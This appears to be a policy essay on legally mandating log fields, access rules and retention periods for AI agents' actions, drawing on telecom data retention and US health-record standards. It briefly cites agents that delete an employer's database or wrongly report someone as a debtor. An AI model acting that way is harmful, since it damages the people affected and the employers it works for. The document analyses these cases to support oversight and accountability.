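Exempting small firms is riskier when the rules cover agents, because a one-person company can give its agent access to a large bank account. A threshold based on the value or type of action would track the risk more closely than staff numbers. The law could also require commercial agent platforms to include the minimum record in their basic price, so that small firms would not have to build anything themselves.

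Open-source developers often publish a harness for free and don't know who uses it. They cannot keep logs they never see, so the duty to keep records should fall on whoever runs the software. A company that sells a hosted version can supply the logging. Publicly funded code for writing and checking the standard fields would help volunteer developers more than an exemption alone, because business users will probably want the fields anyway.

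### Who may read which fields

The CJEU treats access to retained data as an interference with privacy separate from storage. Past practice shows why access needs its own rules. Under the Directive, eleven countries required a judge's approval for every request, but two appeared to require only that the request be in writing. The digital rights group EFF (2025) reports that British local authorities used surveillance powers intended for serious crime to pursue littering and dog fouling, and that an Irish police officer obtained an ex-partner's telephone records.

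A law could give each reader only what that reader needs. The table applies this idea to the thirteen minimum fields.

| Reader | What the reader may see | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Company running the agent | All fields, with employees' names only when there is a reason | Routine use |
| Other party to the transaction | Agent, Action, Terms, Request, Time sent and Outcome, for its own transactions | A mismatch or dispute |
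| Person affected by an action | The same fields as far as they concern that person, plus whether a human approved the action | A request that identifies the action |
| Regulator | All fields for a sample or a suspected violation | A written request with reasons |
| Incident investigator | All fields and any surviving content | A serious incident |
| Court | Whatever it orders the parties to disclose | A lawsuit or prosecution |

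The log should also record who reads it each time, so that a supervisor can find an employee or official who looked up an ex-partner.

People harmed by an agent already have some rights in the EU. Under the GDPR, someone an agent wrongly reported as a debtor can ask the company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them and normally gets an answer within a month. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in an Austrian credit-check case that a company cannot refuse an explanation just by invoking trade secrets. The company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

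This leaves two gaps. First, the person may not know which company's agent was responsible, so a notice of an adverse decision should include the agent's identifier and the record's request number. Second, the GDPR protects only human beings. If the supplier's agent wrongly reported the manufacturer as a bad debtor, the manufacturer would have no GDPR right of access and might have to sue to see the log. A law on agent records could give companies a narrower right to the entries that concern them.

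### How long to keep the records

Retention periods vary widely because the records have different uses.

| Records | Period | What the period reflects |
|---|---|---|
| US truck drivers' logs | 6 months | Inspections of recent driving |
| Logs under the EU AI Act | At least 6 months | A minimum for many kinds of system |
| US agencies' security logs | 12 months, reduced from 30 | Cost of keeping large amounts of unused data |
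| EU bank payments | 13 months for most customers to report an error | Deadline for complaints |
| Most data in the US share-trading audit trail | 3 years | Compromise between cost and enforcement |
| EU anti-money-laundering records | 5 years | Long criminal investigations |

The best statistics on how far back investigators need records to go come from telephone and internet data. In nine EU countries in 2008, 67% of requests concerned data less than three months old, 19% data three to six months old, 12% data six to twelve months old and 2% older data. For internet data alone, a quarter of requests went back more than six months. These figures understate the demand for old data, since investigators seldom ask for records that providers have deleted. Member states told the European Commission that older data could be crucial in investigating complex financial crimes, which often come to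 light only after several months.

Data retention practice varies across the EU. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) describes Italian rules under which traffic data is in effect kept for six years, while Germany was not enforcing its general retention duty. Most member states favour a period of about one year.

Rules for agents could set different retention periods for the minimum record and the full content. Keeping the thirteen fields of a payment for a little over 13 months would cover the usual deadline for reporting a payment error. At a million actions a day, this would add about $60 a year in storage costs. A company could delete prompts and documents after perhaps 30 days unless something had gone wrong.

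An incident or complaint would then trigger a "quick freeze", an order to preserve whatever still exists. Privacy groups have long proposed this as an alternative to general retention of telephone data. Most governments disagree because a freeze cannot recover deleted data or help when police do not yet have a suspect. The lack of a suspect is less of a problem with agents because the company is usually known, and the minimum record would partly make up for deleted data. The order would have to reach the model provider before the provider deletes its own copy, and it would come too late for errors that nobody notices within 30 days.

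### What regulators need to use the data

Regulators gain little from a right of access if they cannot read the data they receive. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that an EU expert group on police access to data called for standard retention and transmission formats, because inconsistent formats made analysis harder. Some governments see no need to standardise requests between their own police and providers.

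For routine supervision, the regulator would need software to check the fields, secure storage for the data it receives, and staff who understand both agents and the industry concerned. It would not need every company's whole log, because it could check a random sample. If 1% of a company's payments lacked a required approval, a random sample of 300 payments would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, since the chance of finding none is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.

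Sampling is much worse at finding rare errors. If one payment in a million were a duplicate, the regulator would need to sample about three million records for the same chance of finding one. A more practical rule would require the company and its bank to compare their records automatically and report mismatches. The regulator would then test whether the comparison works.

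## Choosing how much the law should fix

Sampling logs and comparing them with a bank's records works only if companies have recorded the right facts, and a law can push them to do so in several ways. In January 2026, NIST (2026) asked for comments on securing AI agents, to inform voluntary guidelines. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a Technology Policy Institute digest by Wallsten and Lam (2026), counts more than 80 substantive responses. Most wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks, and trade associations wanted guidance to stay voluntary. But the non-profit Partnership on AI, the monitoring company Splunk and the think tank CSET all said standards for logging and observability were underdeveloped.

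### Four premises behind a mandate

The argument for a mandate needs all four of these premises:

1. Serious agent incidents cross company boundaries.
2. Reconstructing them requires common fields.
3. Companies will not supply those fields on their own.
4. A legal rule can supply them and stay current.

TechNet (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, opposes prescriptive rules but supports much of the first premise. It told NIST that organisations often cannot reliably tell who deployed an agent or on whose behalf it acts, particularly when the agent works across several organisations. According to Wallsten and Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both noted that existing federal incident definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The gloves agent is an example, since nobody broke into anything.

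Many failures stay inside one company, though. If an agent deletes its own employer's database, the employer has the log and a strong reason to read it. There is no reliable count of how many incidents stay internal and how many involve another organisation. But payments, contracts and outgoing data always have a recipient, usually in another organisation, so failures in those actions are much more likely to cross company lines than failures in tool calls generally.

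Several sources support the second premise. Kotz reports that two industry coalitions, on cybersecurity and digital identity, told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct events and distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting agent incidents, argues that regulators need technical standardisation to achieve their goals. The newsletter Asimov's Addendum (2025) predicts that standardised telemetry will let auditors compare systems and move data between tools. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) also calls for standard formats, but for the researchers who test agents.

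Readers can convert logs from one format to another, which is a good argument against requiring a common encoding. Dai and colleagues needed at most 26 lines of code for each of five harnesses, and an AI model can now write such a script in minutes. But conversion cannot supply facts missing from the logs, so the second premise supports requiring certain fields much better than it supports requiring a file type.

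The most interesting disagreement about the third premise is over why logs contain so little detail. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) blames legal uncertainty. Its example is a hospital whose agent processes insurance claims. The hospital needs detailed logs to detect manipulation, but those logs contain health data that privacy law requires it to minimise. US regulators have penalised companies for opposite reasons. They acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for weak safeguards on its surveillance technology, and ordered the alcohol delivery company Drizly to delete data it no longer needed. A company that is unsure what it may legally record will record less, and small companies are least able to afford legal advice. ICLE therefore wants NIST to define what telemetry is needed for security, so that other agencies can protect companies that collect it.

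If ICLE is right, removing the legal risk would improve logs without a mandate. It would probably improve the logging of security data, which companies already want, but would do less for the logging of facts that mainly help the other side in a dispute, such as a missing approval.

The fourth premise has the worst record. The US government withdrew its own logging mandate after five years, and the revised rule for car recorders will take almost 16 years to reach every vehicle. Defenders of the premise can point to US health records, where regulators required both a set of fields and a format and found a way to update them.

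### How US health-record rules handle new versions

From 2009, the US government paid doctors and hospitals more than $30 billion to adopt electronic records. By 2015, 96% of hospitals had a certified system, but systems from different vendors often could exchange little data. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, regulators had to require access to records through software interfaces "without special effort". The federal health IT office wrote the detailed rule in 2020 and divided the problem into two parts.

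USCDI, the United States Core Data for Interoperability, is a list of required data such as allergies, medicines and laboratory results. It defines each item and often names the code list to use. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) sets the format for exchanging the data and the way one program requests them from another. To get a patient's allergies, an app requests records of the type `AllergyIntolerance` and receives the same field names from every certified system. Inside the hospital, the vendor can store allergies however it likes, because the rule applies only to the data the system sends out.

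Vendors had until the end of 2022 to offer the interface. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays less to hospitals without certified software, which gives them a reason to buy it. Vendors that obstruct data exchange risk fines of up to $1 million per violation.

US regulations can normally adopt only a particular edition of an outside standard, so each update needs a new rule. The health IT office, which publishes a new version of USCDI each year, works around this by setting a minimum version and approving newer ones for optional use. Vendors must support the minimum but can move to any newer approved version and keep their certification. The 2020 rule set version 1 as the minimum, and a later rule raised it to version 3 from January 2026. This let vendors adopt new fields years before they became compulsory and gave slower ones time to catch up.

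Hospital data exchange has increased. In federal survey figures, 46% of hospitals could send, receive, find and integrate outside records in 2018. In 2023, 70% did all four at least sometimes, and 43% did so routinely. About 71% routinely had outside information available, but 42% reported that their clinicians often used it. The rise began well before the FHIR deadline and there is no comparison group, so nobody can attribute all of it to the rule. The figures do show that a market can improve under a detailed federal format.

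The certification tests were easier to cheat on than their designers had hoped. In 2017 the vendor eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle allegations that it had done so. Prosecutors alleged that it had programmed in only the drug codes the test required, instead of the full list, and that its certified software did not accurately record users' actions in its audit log.

Missing data is also more likely to be noticed in health records than in agent logs. Doctors and patients want the data for treatment, so someone complains when an allergy is missing, whereas an empty approval field in an agent log could go unnoticed until a lawsuit.

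### The case against a mandate

**The technology is too young.** TechNet asks the government to recognise that agents are at an early stage and to leave room for experiments. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on NIST's Request for Information* (2026) warns against rigid frameworks and recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under supervision. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, wants government to define safety outcomes and leave the building of agents to industry. It thinks aviation regulators increasingly take this approach.

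OpenTelemetry's changing conventions are good evidence for this view, but the parts that change fastest describe how agents work. Payee, amount, approver and outcome long predate agents, and a new model architecture is unlikely to change what they mean. Aviation is also an awkward example for CCIA, because US rules list up to 91 items that a flight recorder must capture. The objection is stronger for the newer fields, because engineers have not settled how to record a delegation chain that passes through six agents, or what counts as a new version of a harness that updates itself every night.

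**Companies will comply in form only.** Early reports of swap trades had empty fields, and some truck-log providers allegedly sold extra driving hours. An agent operator could similarly fill every field with "not applicable". Zhao and colleagues make the strongest version of this objection, which is that no required field can reveal an action the operator never recorded.

The usual proposal for catching false entries is to compare them with a second record, such as the bank's. Outside payments, a second record is often unavailable, so a mandate that covers many kinds of action will produce many entries that nobody can check. Defenders of a mandate can still argue that a false entry is easier to punish than the absence of a record, because it shows who made the false statement and when.

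**Large vendors will write the standard.** ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of a giant cloud company. TechNet similarly fears that identity schemes that charge for admission could shut out start-ups and open-source projects.

Wallsten and Lam think capture is difficult for now because the respondents work at many layers of the industry, none of them dominated by one firm. They worry more about the process of choosing, because everyone else has to build on whichever design NIST picks for agent identity, and its inventor keeps a lasting advantage. Two supporters of one current bill illustrate the concern. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed to NIST an agent naming service anchored in domain names. Infoblox, which sells software for managing the domain name system, praised the bill for promoting standards built on that system.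 Both may be right on the merits. A vendor has less to gain from a law that lists facts to record than from one that chooses an identity architecture. But even the first kind of law needs someone to define "agent identifier", and the companies with staff to spare will attend the most meetings about that definition.

**Laws will conflict across jurisdictions.** CCIA warns of overlapping and contradictory laws, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that an agent may operate in several jurisdictions at once. The German manufacturer of an agent, its American model provider and a customer in Singapore could each face different telemetry requirements.

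Governments disagree less on basic principles than this suggests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a similar baseline in several jurisdictions. It cites a Chinese framework that calls for operators of large models to log system and user activity, and Chinese security advice that recommends a complete log audit mechanism in open-source agents. Real conflicts are more likely over how long to keep data, who may read it and whether it may leave the country. A company can record one set of facts and delete them on different dates, but it cannot easily obey one government's order to disclose a log and another's order to keep it within its borders. Swaps regulators eventually agreed on common definitions, but only after companies had built systems for the earlier, incompatible rules.

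### Six instruments compared

| Instrument | What it can achieve | How it fails | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare duty to log | A log exists | The log lacks the fact in dispute | Auditors often cannot decide whether an action complied |
| Required fields in any encoding, with a published mapping | The same facts with the same meanings | Mappings are wrong or out of date | A company with thousands of payments never reports an unknown outcome |
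| Named standard adopted by reference | Common meanings and a common encoding | The software moves on and the law does not | Companies keep one log for engineers and another for the regulator |
| Compulsory submission to a regulator | Searches across companies | Volume and errors overwhelm the staff | Staff spend most of their time cleaning data |
| Government purchasing conditions | Better logs from government suppliers | Buyers grant waivers, or vendors confine the logs to a public-sector edition | Waivers increase with each purchasing round |
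| Legal protection for following a standard | A reason to adopt it voluntarily | Companies with good paperwork escape liability for bad records | Companies claim the protection but cannot produce the records |

A published mapping is a list that translates a company's own names into the legal ones. The manufacturer's might include these lines:

```
pay.dest_iban       ->  Terms: payee
pay.amount_cents    ->  Terms: amount (divide by 100)
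status = "ok"       ->  Outcome: confirmed
status = "err"      ->  Outcome: refused
status = "timeout"  ->  Outcome: unknown
```

The mapping takes little work to write, and the company can keep its existing software. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), the February draft of the conversation-record format discussed earlier, already defines a common representation into which several existing agent formats can be translated. But the mapping can also hide an error. If the harness files timeouts under "err", every payment with an unknown outcome is recorded as refused, and the auditor's program will never look for a duplicate.

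Compulsory submission of telemetry needs the strongest privacy justification. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

Of these options, purchasing conditions have advanced furthest in the US Congress. In September 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Gottheimer's office says in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that NIST would write standards for finding, verifying and controlling agents, and that federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the standards should cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions. Neither description mentions a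 common set of log fields.

Extending the requirement to contractors would fill one gap in the withdrawn logging memorandum, which bound agencies but not their suppliers. Suppliers may then give other customers the same logs to avoid the cost of maintaining two versions, but they would not have to. A purchasing rule may also fail to change what agencies use, as happened with GOSIP, when agencies formally complied but went on using something else. Buyers can ask better questions without any new law. Zhao and colleagues advise them to ask vendors who or what writes each record and, for any "tamper-proof" log, which record the agent does not write.

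Legal protection is closest to what ICLE wants. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised security framework a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches. For agent logs, a government could promise not to penalise companies for excessive monitoring if they keep the minimum fields for no longer than a stated period. Protecting companies against claims by people whom an agent has harmed would be a much larger concession, because someone like the stranger whom the supplier's agent reported as a debtor would lose a remedy if the company had logged the mistake properly.

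### Voluntary standards and Circular A-119

A 1995 law and Circular A-119, a White House budget office policy last revised in 2016, require US agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless doing so would be illegal or impractical. An agency that chooses a government-unique standard has to explain why.

The circular defines a voluntary consensus body by how it makes decisions. Such a body is open to interested parties, balances their interests, follows due process, offers appeals and seeks general agreement. The IETF has an appeals procedure, but its drafts on agent records have no official standing yet. OpenTelemetry accepts contributions from anyone, though an agency would have to judge whether monitoring vendors have more influence than the auditors and members of the public who also need the logs. The circular does not bind Congress or stop an agency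 from making a voluntary standard compulsory. The health rules combine a privately developed standard with a government one. HL7 develops FHIR, and a federal agency decides what goes into USCDI.

NIST currently follows the same preference and promises to foster industry-led standards in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading AI developers, welcomes the voluntary approach in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026).

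Voluntary agent standards may become binding in practice. *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (National Law Review, 2026) predicts that courts, customers and sector regulators will treat them as the expected level of care. According to the article, NIST's voluntary AI risk framework of January 2023 appeared in executive orders, state laws and federal purchasing requirements within 18 months. Wallsten and Lam list insurance as another way standards could become binding. If they are right, the choice is partly between a duty that legislators debate openly and one that arises through contracts, which can adapt faster but isn't put to a vote.

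### Writing the clauses

If a legislature requires certain telemetry fields for agent actions with outside effects but lets companies choose the encoding, it still has to decide whom the law covers, when it takes effect, how to test compliance, how to update the fields and what happens to companies that ignore it.

**Which agents are covered.** A threshold based on the model is easy to write. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, as described by the Office of Rep. Lieu, would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. That suits a law about shutting down the most powerful models. It would miss the glove manufacturer and nearly everyone else who gives an agent a bank account. A threshold based on the action fits log rules better:

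> A deployer shall keep the prescribed record whenever an agent makes or attempts a payment above €500. Payments toward the same invoice or order count as one payment.

Without the second sentence, companies will split invoices to avoid the clause. If regulators see a cluster of payments at €490, companies are still evading it. The law should also require commercial agent platforms to supply the record and banks to store the request identifier. Otherwise a small deployer could be liable for gaps it cannot fix.

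**Phase-in.** The law could cover payments first, since banks already keep the matching entries, and add data transfers and deletions once drafters have learned from the payment records. Within each record, it could require the settled fields before the delegation chain. A fixed starting date can arrive before the technical specification is ready, as may happen under the EU AI Act, but tying the date to the specification lets whoever writes it delay the law. One compromise is to start the duty 12 months after an official test tool appears, with a default list of fields that applies if no tool exists after three years. Extension requests from companies that have not yet tried the tool would be a sign of trouble.

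A conformance test that checks only field names and data types would have passed most of the bad logs in this field's history. Testers should instead run an agent through simulated tasks, stage events such as a lost reply from the bank, a manager's refusal to approve a request, or a duplicate payment, and compare the log with what happened. The tasks should vary each time so that vendors can't program in the expected answers. Letting vendors certify themselves would be cheaper, but trucking shows the risk. A regulator should worry if nearly every product passes while mismatches between companies' and banks' records stay common.

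The statute should set the parts that change slowly: which actions are covered, what readers must be able to learn from a record, and who may read it. An agency can define the fields by regulation, and a standards body can maintain their names and encodings. As under the health rules, the agency would set a minimum version, approve newer ones and retire old ones after perhaps two years. Each mapping must have its own version number, because a software update can break it without anyone noticing. If most companies still use the minimum version just before it expires, the newer ones are probably too costly or not useful.

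Every two years, the agency could publish figures on how often investigators, auditors and courts used each field, how often it was empty and how often it was wrong. It could then drop unused fields, but it should first check whether investigators would need them after some plausible accident. A flight recorder's rudder readings, for example, are useless on almost every flight but can help explain a crash. An automatic expiry date for the law would force legislators to look at the evidence, though companies may put off spending on a rule that they expect to lapse. Requiring a renewal vote in the fifth year, with the law continuing if no vote takes place, would reduce that problem but also the pressure to review the law.

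**Penalties.** The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. Those amounts make sense for a company with $500 million in AI revenue but would bankrupt a shop. Fines for missing records could instead depend on turnover and on the value of the unrecorded actions. For a first honest error, the regulator could set a deadline to repair the software. The fine for deliberate falsification should be higher than the fine for a missing entry, which must not be lower than the fine for the violation it might conceal. A regulator should quickly become suspicious if companies report losing logs shortly after being asked for them.
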